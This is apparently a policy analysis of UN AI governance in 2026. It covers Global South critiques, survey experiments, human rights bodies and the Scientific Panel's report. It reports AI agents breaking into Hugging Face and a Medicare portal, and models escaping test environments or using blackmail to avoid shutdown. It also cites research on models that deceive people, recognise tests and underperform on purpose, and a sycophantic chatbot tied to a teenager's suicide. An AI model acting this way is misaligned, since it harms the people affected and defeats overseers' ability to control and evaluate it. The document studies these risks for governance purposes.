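
The critics who addressed the UN in 2026 mostly left this intellectual history aside. They talked about power, money and participation.

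### Attention for present harms

Chima (2026), of the Association for Progressive Communications (APC), a network of 73 organizations and 44 associates in over 60 countries, expressed unease in *APC's keynote address at the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, delivered in Geneva on 7 July 2026. Chima said it was tempting to concentrate on the future, although AI had a history to learn from and its development was not inevitable. People were still trying to get digital governance right, Chima said, and were now under great pressure to rush into designing institutions for AI.

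That supports the premise about limited attention. But Chima's worry was about AI governance as a whole, so it would count against a new UN process on AI in farming almost as much as against one on loss of control.

Two coalitions, the Global Digital Justice Forum and the Global South Alliance, had made a stronger complaint four days earlier. They have 45 and 26 member organizations respectively, according to CADE's *The Global Digital Justice Forum and the Global South Alliance*. Their *Joint statement* (2026) makes five demands of the Global Dialogue. In the full text, published by CIPESA (2026), an African digital policy organization, the coalitions wrote that consensus declarations consistently "ignored and underplayed" violations of human rights, damage to democracy and the environment, and discrimination in public services.

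The coalitions did not blame existential-risk talk for what they saw as governments' neglect of present harms. Their joint statement never mentions existential risk or loss of control. The UN's own documents also make it hard to argue that talk of extinction distracted governments from present harms, because the two AI resolutions of 2024 and the Global Digital Compact discuss inequality and human rights at length and never mention extinction. The coalitions may still be right that governments did little about the harms they listed, since listing a harm takes almost no effort.

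Academics make the causal claim more directly. Domínguez Hernández and colleagues argue that influential governance agendas can leave documented harms in a "visibility gap", according to *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of how people come to treat AI as human. Researchers can test whether reading about extinction makes people care less about present harms.

### The survey experiments

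*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi 2025) reports three online experiments with 10,800 people, run between February and June 2024. Hoes and Gilardi registered their hypotheses in advance, so they could not choose a favourable one after seeing the data.

The first study had 3,000 American participants, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. One group read five headlines and opening lines about AI as an existential threat. Other groups read about immediate harms, such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits, and a control group read no headlines. ChatGPT had rewritten real news items in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ in subject but not in style.

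Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how large their impact would be. The table shows the effect of the existential-risk headlines on these ratings. An adjusted p-value near zero means that chance alone would rarely produce such a change, even after correcting for the many hypotheses tested.

| What people rated | Study | Scale | Change in points | Adjusted p-value |
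|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
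| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |

Only one of the seven results for immediate harm is negative, whereas all seven should be if existential-risk talk distracted people. That result, from the second study, is a fall of 0.42 points on a ten-point scale, and it narrowly misses the usual significance threshold of 0.05. The third study, which was larger and had each person rate every statement instead of one picked at random, found a small rise. The plausible range for that effect, worked back from its unadjusted p-value of 0.45, is roughly −0.2 to +0.4. A fall as big as the one in the second study therefore looks unlikely, at least among Americans, but a very small one remains possible. Hoes and Gilardi's statement in the text that they found no consistent evidence of distraction is more careful than their title.

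The participants were also much less receptive to warnings of existential risk than critics fear. Regardless of what they had read, they rated existential harm from AI as less likely than immediate harm, and AI as less capable of causing it.

These findings are weak evidence about diplomats. A survey respondent can rate both dangers 8 out of 10, but a small delegation with one person covering AI, health and trade can't attend two meetings at once. Rankings would force a choice, and Hoes and Gilardi collected some, but they tested the distraction hypothesis on ratings. Their participants read five headlines once, whereas lobbyists and campaigners may work on an official for years. All the participants lived in the United States or Britain, not in the countries whose governments and activists complain most. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* accordingly treats the finding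 as evidence against distraction in individuals, and leaves open whether institutional agendas, funding and regulators' attention are affected. Answering that would require comparing budgets, staff lists and meeting agendas from before and after existential risk became prominent.

The two concerns may also help each other. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* states the general claim in its title. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that messages about extinction have failed to mobilize the public for long, and that concern rises when people hear about jobs, relationships and mental health. If so, a campaigner who fears loss of control has a practical reason to talk about present harms.

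### Warnings that suit the companies

Suspicion of the companies is easy to understand. The two coalitions said in their July statement that a handful of American and Chinese corporations control more than 90% of the world's AI data-centre capacity. *Southern civil society groups call for fair AI governance* (Lean, 2026) cites a RAND analysis in which models from the United States alone drew about 93% of visits to the main language-model sites in August 2025. When a company describes its product as powerful enough to threaten humanity, it is also advertising the product, and its chief executive may end up advising the Security Council.

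The coalitions told the UN that the emerging AI order gives powerful corporations "unbridled impunity", and that the many summits on AI governance had failed to address this. They asked for a binding treaty on transnational corporations. In *Priorities for the United Nations Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026), the Global South Alliance likewise calls for stronger accountability for the largest technology companies. The further claim that existential-risk talk helps companies keep their power comes from writers such as Hanna and Bender, not from these texts.

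*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) analyzes the claim that existential-risk talk distracts from current harms. Supporters of the claim have to show that this talk caused the hype and investment around AI, that it brought technology executives to prominence, and that either of these drew effort away from current harms. The paper questions several of these links, noting that companies have also voiced concern about immediate harms because those harms damage their brands. But it accepts that executives who resist regulation while promoting self-regulation could well distract from current harms.

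Given that concession, it may help to look at what a company asks for after it issues a warning. At a summit on AI safety in Barbados in November 2026, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said AI was in some ways "moving faster than the speed of safety", then argued that it needed to spread faster in the Global South, according to allAfrica (2026). Microsoft would profit from that faster spread. A company that asks for inspectors with the power to halt its own training runs is harder to accuse of self-interest, unless it expects the inspections to hurt its rivals more.

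The best reply is that a warning can be convenient for a company and still be true. People who gain nothing from AI sales have also warned of existential risk. Raja (2026), in *UN*, reported for the Malaysia-based Third World Network that Türk gave such a warning and said in the same speech that delay only benefited the massive technology companies and their owners. In his view, the companies profit when governments fail to act on the danger. Someone who distrusts the companies could reasonably conclude that their safety claims need more outside checking, which people worried about loss of control also want.

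### Safety as a reason to withhold technology

Many developing countries are more worried about the precautions against catastrophic AI risk than about the risk itself. If AI could kill millions of people, an obvious precaution is to limit who gets the best chips, models and know-how.

At a preparatory session for the Global Dialogue on 8 May 2026, Uruguay's delegation spoke for the Group of 77 and China (2026), which represents more than 130 developing countries, and said that restricting technology flows risked widening the AI divide. Five days later, in a session that covered safe AI and human rights, the Group of 77 and China opposed standards "that many countries may lack the capacity to implement". Neither passage mentions extinction. The objection to restricting technology flows also serves China's interests, since American export controls limit the advanced chips it can buy.

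Pakistan's foreign minister, Ishaq Dar, told the Security Council in September that his government took calls to pace frontier AI seriously, but that "pacing must not become a new form of gatekeeping" (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026, *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN*). Nigeria's vice president, Kashim Shettima, was blunter when he delivered his president's statement to the General Assembly, refusing to "surrender our technological future to paranoia".

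How well founded the fear is depends on the type of control. If governments agreed to require a licence to train models above a certain size, a hospital in Lagos that uses an existing model would be unaffected. Almost everyone able to train at that scale is in the United States or China. But if a Nigerian laboratory reached that scale in 2032, it might need permission from a body that those two countries dominate.

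Limits on publishing models would hurt poorer countries much sooner. The South Centre's *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026) asks governments to promote open-source AI, so that countries can adapt systems to their own languages without depending on one supplier. The freedom to copy and alter a model also makes misuse hard to stop. A rule against publishing the most dangerous models would therefore deprive poorer countries of models they could adapt, even if it was not meant to exclude them.

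Defenders of frontier safety rules can answer that most of the burden should fall on a few developers and the states that host them. In the July joint statement, the coalitions want AI cooperation to follow "common but differentiated responsibilities", a principle from climate law that would support this answer. Under it, all states share responsibility for a problem, but richer states do more about it because they did more to cause it. Applied to frontier AI, the principle would mean strict testing where companies build the systems, and help with access and regulation elsewhere.

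Participants at the Barbados summit similarly urged support for an initiative to keep frontier models under human control and for regional pools of processors that would give every country a basic level of computing power, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). Developing countries have good reason to ask for the processors before accepting the controls, because Guterres's fund for AI capacity is still only a proposal.

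### Who chose the agenda

The complaint that existential risk is a rich country's worry is partly about who sets the rules. In Geneva in July, the Group of 77 and China called AI "first and foremost, a development issue", and said AI governance could not succeed if only those with the greatest technological capabilities shaped it. The South Centre agreed on both points. Neither statement mentions loss of control, although the South Centre asked that developing countries have a substantive part in setting safety approaches and evaluation methods.

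Many countries had been absent from earlier international discussions of AI, as the procedural objection assumes. Guterres said that 111 of the countries at the Global Dialogue had never before taken part in a discussion on AI. He presumably meant summits and similar forums, since the General Assembly had adopted its AI resolutions by consensus.

A wider group might not have dropped existential risk. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* argues that wealthy parties in the Global North try to reduce future suffering "while remaining ignorant of actual suffering". It points to disinformation as a nearer danger for the South, one that was disrupting politics in Kenya before language models existed. But it accepts that people should not dismiss existential risks entirely, and objects mainly to ranking them first. In the Advisory Body's 2024 survey,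 experts from outside the Western group were slightly more worried about unintended autonomous actions by AI than those within it.

Who first named a danger matters little to its potential victims. An engineered pandemic would probably kill a larger share of people in countries with few hospitals, whichever country's scientists had warned of it. The sensible response to an unrepresentative agenda is to let more countries revise it. Some have begun to do so and have kept frontier risk on the agenda.

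### Governments that expect to bear the risk

Leaders from Africa, Asia and Latin America came to the UN in September 2026 increasingly concerned about powerful AI after several safety breaches, according to the Reuters report *Developing nations demand greater say in AI governance* (Dunya News, 2026). At the Security Council, the foreign minister of the Democratic Republic of Congo, Thérèse Kayikwamba Wagner, objected to developing countries receiving standards they had not properly helped to write, a position compatible with wanting strict standards.

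Beyond this shared demand for a say, the governments disagreed widely, as Jahangir and Hendrix's survey of their speeches shows:

- Türkiye's president called for a UN convention on AI.
- Argentina's president promised not to regulate pre-emptively and to limit the liability of companies that operate with AI agents.
- India's foreign minister defended each nation's right to develop its own models.
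- South Africa and the Democratic Republic of Congo linked their claims to the minerals that AI hardware requires.

Pakistan belongs on both sides of the argument over safety, because a government can fear both an AI system that nobody controls and one that a more powerful state controls. Geo News' *Pakistan urges human control over AI, warns against technological exclusion* (2026) reports Dar's concerns about human control and exclusion. A year earlier, at another Council debate, Pakistan's defence minister had warned that AI must not become "a tool of coercion", Dawn's *Pakistan calls for AI to be regulated under UN charter* reports.

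Barbados has gone furthest in treating loss of control as a problem for small states. Its prime minister, Mia Mottley, co-hosted the November summit with the UN. *古特雷斯呼吁建立人工智能风险管理多边框架* (Tan, 2026) reports that she argued there that safety and inclusion were inseparable, because a country that can't understand or regulate AI systems can't protect its people. This reverses the usual objection by making exclusion a reason to care about frontier risk, since Barbados could be harmed by an accident that began in a foreign laboratory it had no power to inspect.

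Mottley also agreed, when asked, that a frontier laboratory should pay if its agent hacked a bank in Barbados, and that her government should have a "kill switch" to cut off access to a company's models. She would make the switch a condition of sale. That would help if a model the country had bought began to misbehave, but not in a case like Australia's in June, when OpenAI's agent got into the Medicare portal from outside. A small state needs influence over rules in the United States and China, as well as over its own purchases, to protect itself against that kind of intrusion.

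Experts in the Global South have also raised existential risk. Research ICT Africa's *Reflections on AI governance from AI for Good Summit* (2025), written a year before the OpenAI incidents, says the prospect of superintelligence raises "existential questions about maintaining human control". It also criticizes the leading developers' safety policies for being voluntary and reflecting their own view of the threats. A think tank in Mumbai proposed the Global Compact on Extreme AI Risks. At its launch, Greminger (2026), a Swiss diplomat, spoke of existential risks to humanity's future, and the speakers listed in ICT4Peace's *New Report Finds Emerging AI Safety Convergence* (2026) included experts from Africa and Asia.

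### Civil society's red lines before and after July 2026

Rights groups in the Global South were already asking for red lines before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. In the spring of 2026, the Global South Alliance asked the UN to define which AI applications are incompatible with human rights, democracy and the well-being of society, according to CADE's *Global South Alliance calls for rights-based and inclusive UN AI governance process*. The July joint statement gave examples, and on 31 July, after the Dialogue, both coalitions and three others published a longer list in the Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* (2026).

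| System or use to prohibit or suspend | Joint statement, 3 July | Five coalitions, 31 July |
|---|---|---|
| Biometric surveillance | Yes | Yes |
| Social scoring | Yes | Yes |
| Autonomous weapons | Yes | Yes |
| Spyware | Yes | Not listed |
| Manipulative or deceptive design | Not listed | Yes |
| Systems that significantly increase chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats | Not listed | Yes |
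| Systems that people cannot shut down | Not listed | Not listed |

Including chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats adds catastrophic misuse to a list that otherwise covers familiar human rights concerns. The five coalitions justified the whole list by human rights law, and cited the General Assembly's call in resolution 78/265 to stop using certain systems. They also wrote that accountability after harm is insufficient, and asked for a precautionary approach as the baseline for developing and deploying AI. The July joint statement had already endorsed precaution, so their position on it had not changed.

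They also mentioned AI agents, and thought the risk of harm rose significantly as assistants began to work across many applications and devices. But they worried mainly that people would find it harder to challenge a decision or obtain a remedy. They wanted an accountable person in the process, and did not discuss agents escaping their developers' control.

The evidence does not show that the Hugging Face break-in led the coalitions to lengthen their list. Their substantive recommendations do not mention it, and three of the five coalitions had not signed the earlier statement and may have brought their own priorities. The Scientific Panel's report and the discussions in Geneva could also have prompted the change. The Medicare breach played no part, because it did not become public until September. The second Global Dialogue, in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, will be the next obvious occasion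 for the coalitions to decide whether their list should include systems that nobody can shut down.

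## What the UN's human rights bodies can do about loss of control

Campaigners who take complaints about surveillance or discrimination to the UN's human rights bodies would naturally go to the same people about an AI system that nobody can shut down. How much help they got would depend on whether those bodies can serve as an institutional home for loss of control. An institutional home is a body with the mandate, expertise and powers to deal with a given risk continuously, which gives three tests:

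1. Mandate: may the body act on a dangerous system before it has harmed anyone, without asking states for new authority?
2. Expertise: can its own staff judge a developer's claim that a model is safe?
3. Powers: can it get information that a company would rather keep, and make the company stop?

Working "continuously" also requires enough money, because a body that has to cancel meetings can't keep up with a technology that changes every few months.

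### Applying the tests to an escaped agent

Suppose an AI agent gets out of a test environment at a laboratory in California and spends two days on the open internet. It harms nobody before engineers notice and shut it down.

| Body | What it could do | Where it would get stuck |
|---|---|---|
| OHCHR | Write to the company and the US government, and publish its view of their duties | Neither has to answer |
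| Human Rights Council | Order an investigation by majority vote | Investigators could not force the company to hand over its records |
| Treaty bodies | Ask the United States, at its next review under the civil and political covenant, how it supervises developers | Reviews are years apart, and the findings are not enforceable |
| Special rapporteurs | Send the company questions, then publish them with any reply | They need the government's consent to visit |

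The mandates of all four bodies cover loss of control fairly well. The General Assembly created the post of High Commissioner in 1993 and made the holder responsible for promoting and protecting all human rights. It set up the Human Rights Council in 2006 and told members to help prevent violations as well as respond to emergencies. The Human Rights Committee takes the view that a state can fail in its duty to protect life before anyone dies, which covers an AI agent that has done no harm yet. Special rapporteurs, the unpaid experts whom the Council appoints to follow a theme or a country, have less freedom. A rapporteur on privacy would find it hard to justify an inquiry into an agent's escape if it affected nobody's data.

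The UN's human rights bodies are weak on technical expertise. OHCHR knows a lot about how companies should look for harm, but much less about how to test a model. Its B-Tech project, which applies the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights to technology companies, began work in July 2026 on building human rights due diligence into the design of AI products, according to Global Network Initiative's *Governing AI Together* (2026). Good due diligence would make a company consider what might happen if its AI agent escaped, but OHCHR would have to rely on outside scientists, government testing institutes or the company itself to check the answer.

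OHCHR can more easily interpret the law. In June 2026 it published a study of states' obligations throughout the life of an AI system, summarized in the University of Padova Human Rights Centre's *United Nations High Commissioner for Human Rights* (2026). That scope is useful because it includes testing, which resolution 78/265's call to stop certain systems does not cover.

The Council's strongest power is to investigate. No member has a veto, so a majority could order an inquiry into American laboratories even if the United States objected. Universal Rights Group's *The Inside Track* (2026) lists eight investigative bodies that were due to discuss their work with the Council in September 2026, and all eight dealt with countries, including Sudan, Myanmar and Iran. Such investigators often cannot enter the country, so they rely on satellite images, leaked documents and interviews with people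 who have left.

Some of those methods would work for AI. Hugging Face had its own evidence of what OpenAI's agents did on its systems, and former lab employees may be willing to talk. If an agent cut off power to hospitals, the Council could hear from patients' families, which testing institutes are not set up to do. But when an agent escapes and harms nobody, nearly all the records and witnesses are inside the company. The Council's investigators would therefore be much more useful after a disaster than after a near miss, even though investigating near misses might help prevent disasters.

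Public pressure also depends on what outsiders can find out. OHCHR keeps a list of companies with certain business activities in Israeli settlements, and named 112 of them when it first published the list in 2020. Outsiders can often check for themselves whether a company operates in a settlement, but they can't easily check how well a laboratory seals its test environments. A list of careless AI developers would therefore depend largely on what the developers chose to disclose.

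### Money

In August 2026, Deputy High Commissioner Awa Dabo said that OHCHR's approved regular budget for the year was $221 million, down from $246 million in 2025, and that the office had received authority to spend only about 80% of it (United Nations, *Organizational meeting of the sixty-third session of the Human Rights Council*). Each rapporteur could make roughly one country visit a year. The Council's Advisory Committee, a think tank of 18 experts that could reasonably study frontier AI, had not been able to hold its August session.

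The Council had already expressed concern in July 2025 that OHCHR could not deliver some of the work the Council had ordered for that year or the next (UN Geneva, 2025). More changes may be coming, since the UN faces a major restructuring (Velez, 2026, *UN Human Rights Council once again navigates troubled waters*).

OHCHR could hire a few engineers if states paid for them. At present, they would compete for funding with staff the office already needs. Dabo said hiring restrictions were hindering the office's work in the Democratic Republic of Congo, where it needs specialists such as forensic scientists. A High Commissioner would have to justify spending scarce money on frontier models instead.

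### The speech of 7 September 2026

Türk spent a few minutes of his half-hour opening speech to the Council on AI and most of the rest on war, repression and inequality. He sided with people inside the industry who see advanced AI as a possible "existential risk to humanity". He considered a system "too powerful" if it breaks out of a test environment or uses blackmail to avoid a shutdown. He called for "cast iron guarantees" on safety and security before it was too late. At a minimum, he wanted countries that host AI or belong to its supply chains to agree on red lines. He also asked for independent verification and closer cooperation on security within the industry, and promised to write to AI companies.

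He then turned to the "human rights impacts" of AI on employment, democracy and the environment, and described human rights as a way to navigate all these issues. Although he had introduced the whole passage as being about threats to rights, he didn't say which right an escaped AI system would violate, and he described what he wanted done about such systems mostly in the terms of safety engineering. He relied on insiders' fears and offered no assessment by his own office.

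When journalists asked his office what he meant, a spokesperson said failures of powerful AI systems could disrupt critical infrastructure and democratic institutions, according to Reuters' *AI could pose 'existential' risk to humanity, UN rights chief warns* (2026). She cited the Hugging Face break-in as a sign that frontier capabilities were advancing faster than safeguards. Such disruption could be catastrophic, but it would fall far short of human extinction.

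The two examples in the speech rest on different kinds of evidence. Gizmodo's *UN human rights chief says a handful of men have almost unlimited* suggests that Türk was thinking of the Hugging Face break-in and research on blackmail that Anthropic published in 2025. The break-in happened to a real company, while the models in Anthropic's research threatened fictional people in scenarios written to put the models under pressure. Governments that wanted to turn his remark into a red line would have to decide whether conduct in a staged test counts.

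They would also have to decide what an escape proves about a model. An escape may depend more on how secure the test environment was than on how capable the model is, since a fairly weak model can get out of a badly sealed environment and a very capable one might stay inside a good one. The Next Web's *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI* (2026) points out that the EU's prohibitions concern how people use AI and do not limit a system's capabilities. Türk was asking for a kind of rule with few precedents.

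The Next Web also reports that he named OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, but the transcript of the speech contains no company names. He therefore did not use public naming, one of his office's few means of pressure.

### What he had said before

At an event during a Council session in July 2023, Türk said he preferred AI regulation that built human rights into every stage of a system's life. He thought regulation based on risk alone left too much to developers' self-assessment. Two years later, UN News (2025) reported that he was hopeful about regulation, including through the new UN mechanisms on AI, and spoke of a "window of opportunity".

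By November 2025 he sounded more worried. He told a UN forum on business and human rights that generative AI posed "clear and present" threats to privacy, political participation, free expression and work, according to an AFP report on SpaceDaily. Without proper safeguards, he added, AI could become "a modern-day Frankenstein's monster". The practical step he announced there was an OHCHR helpdesk on business and human rights (UN News, 2025).

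He used the Frankenstein image again in his February 2026 interview with Sharma, and explained it as developing something "that you don't control anymore". So he had talked about losing control before September. But his example in February was hate speech against the Rohingya in Myanmar, which people wrote and social media platforms spread. In September his examples were AI systems that acted against their developers' wishes.

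His proposed remedies also changed. In February he wanted companies to assess the human rights impact of their products, which he compared to the long testing of new medicines. In September he wanted states to agree on limits and independent people to check compliance. Independent checks were consistent with his distrust of company self-assessment, which goes back to 2023. The new element was the escaped system. Human rights law had not changed since February, and the incidents of July 2026 most likely prompted the addition, since his own office cited one of them.

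### The letter and the replies

Türk kept his promise on 14 September with an open letter, which he sent to countries as well as AI developers, according to AFP's *UN calls for 'urgent action' to rein in AI* (2026). It is a better guide than the speech to what a rights mandate can contribute. As Global Issues' *Countries must increase AI regulation to avoid ‘existential risks’* (2026) reports, he called voluntary self-regulation "nowhere near sufficient" and told the few states that host frontier companies that they had a particular obligation to make those companies act responsibly. He asked these states to do three things:

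- make companies report serious incidents
- verify what AI systems can do
- require human rights due diligence

He also urged the United States and China to align their approaches, so that competition between them would not drag standards down.

In the letter, Türk said that unchecked AI development threatens the rights to life, food, privacy, health and security. This connected AI's risks to states' duties, which the speech had not done, because a threat to life engages a state's duty to protect people from private companies. His requests resemble the duty to supervise that courts have already applied to dangerous sites such as rubbish tips. He used the word "existential" less carefully, applying it to risks to "every aspect of our lives".

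No AI company appears to have answered Türk in public. The industry's attention was on an essay that Dario Amodei of Anthropic had published two days before the letter. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei called for outside evaluation of models, coordination among companies and cooperation among governments. Leaders at OpenAI, Google and xAI agreed with it. Türk welcomed the essay and added that governments must act as well.

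The High Commissioner's relations with the United States, the most important host government, were poor before he mentioned extinction. The United States and Russia had both opposed his second term in July, Reuters noted, and the Trump administration had disengaged from the Human Rights Council the year before. He also used the September speech to demand accountability for deaths in American immigration custody. A High Commissioner has to be able to make such demands, but they leave him badly placed to ask Washington for access to its laboratories, a difficulty that a technical inspectorate would not have.

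Rights groups did not unite around Türk's warning either. In October, 84 signatories, mostly academics, organizations and technical experts from outside the richest countries, published an open letter called *Centering Human Rights in AI Governance*. Pielemeier (2026), in *Converging Concerns, Diverging Approaches*, compares it with a July statement by 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies and two letters about independent evaluation. He runs the Global Network Initiative, which co-leads the project behind the October letter. All four texts express concern about the pace of AI and support independent oversight. But the rights letter focuses on inequality and gaps in regulators' capacity, while the employees wanted the US government to help gain time to deal with emerging risks. Few people signed more than one of the letters, and Pielemeier complains of a lack of coordination. A month after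 Türk raised both sets of concerns in one speech, their advocates were still organizing separately.

### What the Council adopted

The Council session that Türk opened closed on 7 October with a new resolution on the implications of AI for human rights. According to ISHR's *HRC63* (2026), civil society groups welcomed the resolution's recognition that AI affects economic, social and cultural rights and can damage the environment, and that the wealth it creates is highly concentrated. They regretted that Council members had not dealt properly with surveillance or with freedom of assembly and association, and they wanted stronger language on marginalized groups.

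The rights groups did not mention loss of control among the things they welcomed in the Council's resolution or the things they found missing. Whether or not the resolution includes a passage on loss of control, Türk's warning seems to have had little influence on what the groups looked for.

AI also came up in an accessibility resolution that China proposed on behalf of 47 countries and the Council adopted by consensus on 5 October. According to Xinhua's *Human Rights Council adopts China-proposed resolution on accessibility for all* (2026), China's ambassador said it called on countries to prioritize safety, security, innovation and fairness when they develop and use digital technologies. The resolution aimed to make information and communications easier for everyone to use.

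### Speaking about the risk and carrying it

A rights mandate clearly allows its holder to speak about loss of control, but Türk's September speech is much weaker evidence that the mandate is enough to deal with the risk. Almost everything he asked for would be done by others: states would agree on the red lines, independent experts would verify compliance, and companies would improve their security. His own immediate contribution was a letter, and the Council has not visibly followed it up.

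Human rights bodies can still help put a future danger on the agenda by speaking about it. In 2013 Christof Heyns, then the special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, told the Council that states should suspend the development of weapons that choose and attack targets on their own, which were still largely a prospect. His call helped bring the issue to a more suitable forum. The following year governments began discussing it under a UN convention on conventional weapons, where delegations could bring disarmament and military experts. That forum has been slow, though, and in September 2026 Türk was still calling for a ban.

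The UN's human rights bodies could do more about loss of control than give speeches, and they would need no new powers to do it. The Human Rights Committee could ask the United States which incidents it requires frontier developers to report. The Human Rights Council could commission a study of host states' obligations to people while a dangerous system is still being tested. OHCHR could send each developer specific questions, publish the answers, and name the developers that gave none. These steps would make it harder for a government to ignore its duty to supervise, but it would still need people who understand the tests to judge whether a particular model is safe to run.

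## The Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance

The UN now has people who understand such tests, though they don't work for its human rights bodies. In resolution 79/325 of August 2025, the General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose 40 experts assess the evidence, and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, an annual meeting where governments and others discuss how to respond. The Advisory Body had proposed versions of both in 2024. The Panel's preliminary report of July 2026 covers loss of control and human rights within a few pages of each other, so it is useful for judging whether the two framings fit in one document.

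### What the General Assembly set up

The Panel produces an annual report on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI, and can publish thematic briefs in between. The Assembly gave the Dialogue seven topics:

- safe, secure and trustworthy AI systems
- gaps in countries' capacity to use and develop AI
- the social, economic, ethical, cultural, linguistic and technical implications of AI
- how well different countries' approaches to governing AI work together
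- human rights
- transparency, accountability and human oversight
- open-source software, open data and open AI models

Loss of control does not appear by name, though a delegate could raise it under safe AI or human oversight.

The Assembly also set two limits. The first is that the Panel's work must be relevant to policy but must not prescribe it. At the launch of the report on 1 July, Bengio said recommendations would politicize the Panel's work and damage its ability to provide evidence, according to UN Transcripts, an automatic record of UN meetings. His co-chair, the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa, said the limit made the report usable in Washington, Beijing and Manila. A reporter asked why the Panel had not said whether an international body should analyse models before their release. Both co-chairs replied that recommendations were not their job, and Ressa said the prescribing would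 happen at the Dialogue the following week.

The second limit confines both bodies to the non-military domain. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI therefore left out autonomous weapons and military-related malicious use of chemical and biological technologies. It could still study a terrorist's use of a model to make a pathogen, but probably not an agent that escaped from a defence ministry.

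### Who sits on the Panel

Guterres issued an open call for candidates, and more than 2,600 applied. Three UN bodies, including UNESCO, reviewed them, and he sent the General Assembly a list of 40. On 12 February 2026 the Assembly appointed all 40 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining. The United States had let the Assembly create the Panel by consensus six months earlier, but its delegate called the Panel an overreach of the UN's mandate. According to Euronews (2026), Guterres said the Panel would let all states engage on an equal footing, whatever their technological capacity.

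The members serve in a personal capacity and come from 37 countries. Only China, Germany and the United States have two members each, so the American vote did not keep American scientists off the Panel. Besides computer scientists, the members include physicists, doctors, economists and a philosopher. Of the two co-chairs, Bengio is known for warning about AI that people can't control, and Ressa for her work on disinformation and the damage it does to democracy.

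The Carnegie Endowment (2024) warned that a purely technical, scientist-led UN process could dilute the content on AI risks. It wanted a separate group of independent scientists to keep publishing an annual report only on the risks of advanced AI. The *International AI Safety Report*, which Bengio also leads, is such a publication, and the Panel cites it several times.

Ressa's account of the drafting gives this warning some support. She said that 40 people from different backgrounds build towards the centre rather than drift towards the most alarming claim, and she called the result "the minimum we all agree on". That slightly overstates the agreement, since under the Panel's disclaimer no member has to endorse every point. The members also wrote the report in about a month and a half. Any strong claim in it had survived a lot of negotiation, but a weak claim is harder to interpret because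 it might reflect either limited evidence or a compromise.

### Loss of control and human rights in the July report

The report covers seven domains, listed in its announcement (United Nations, 2026). Loss of control comes up mainly in the chapters on security and governance and in a section on AI agents. Human rights share a chapter with information and democracy and also have their own section.

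| | Loss of control | Human rights |
|---|---|---|
| Main evidence | Research on models that deceive people, recognize tests or resist being shut down | Counts of abusive images, studies of bias, regulators' decisions, lawsuits |
| People already harmed | None identified | Children, women, minorities and others |
| Central claim | Reliable ways of keeping control do not yet exist, or are underdeveloped | AI is already changing how people enjoy their rights, partly for the worse |
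| Remedies | Better tests, monitoring after release, incident reports, measurable human oversight | Transparency, due diligence, impact assessments, designing systems around rights |

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI cites several studies in discussing the risk of losing control of AI. One is a 2024 survey of research on AI deception, which the Panel describes as a system systematically misleading people about its knowledge, plans or capabilities. The Panel also cites a 2025 study for the finding that models can often tell when they are being tested, and another for the finding that they can deliberately do badly on a test. Together, these findings suggest that a dangerous model could pass a safety test it ought to fail. But the paragraph with the Panel's main conclusion, that the risk of losing control "grows significantly" as systems get more agency, has no citation.

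The human rights sections contain more evidence of harm to real people. In 2025 the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, assessed more than 8,000 AI-generated images and videos of child sexual abuse. By one estimate, 1.2 million children in 11 countries of the Global South have had their images turned into sexualized deepfakes. Other passages are more like the warnings about control. On privacy, members wrote that AI has expanded the capacity to monitor whole populations, but they did not count the people whom governments and companies have monitored.

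The report's executive summary makes a stronger claim about control than its chapter on governance. In the summary, members wrote that reliable methods for retaining control over highly autonomous AI "are lacking". In the governance chapter, they wrote that such methods "remain underdeveloped", which leaves open the possibility that some partly work. Members also wrote that the gap between AI's capabilities and effective risk management "may lead to catastrophic outcomes", but did not say how likely that was.

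Near the end, the Panel lists subjects on which it can't yet draw confident conclusions, including AI's effect on jobs and how much AI could help non-state actors cause a pandemic. Loss of control isn't on the list, though it seems to belong there at least as much as job losses do, since members inferred that danger largely from laboratory results. The omission may mean little, because the list gives only examples.

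Members suggested remedies despite the ban on prescribing policy. They called the shift to AI agents a change that "demands action", and wrote that human oversight should become a measurable objective, with clear expectations about when people intervene. They thought shared international standards could prevent a race to the bottom between companies and countries. They also described due diligence and impact assessments across the whole AI life cycle as a promising approach to protecting human rights.

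### Where the two subjects meet

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI connects the two subjects most clearly through alignment, meaning whether an AI system's behaviour matches human goals and values. Its examples of alignment risks are bias, deception, sycophancy and loss of control. A sycophantic chatbot flatters its users and reinforces what they already think, whether or not it is true. The Panel's report includes the case of a 14-year-old boy who took his own life. His mother testified to the US Congress that a chatbot had drawn him into an intense fantasy and had not suggested professional help when he disclosed severe distress.

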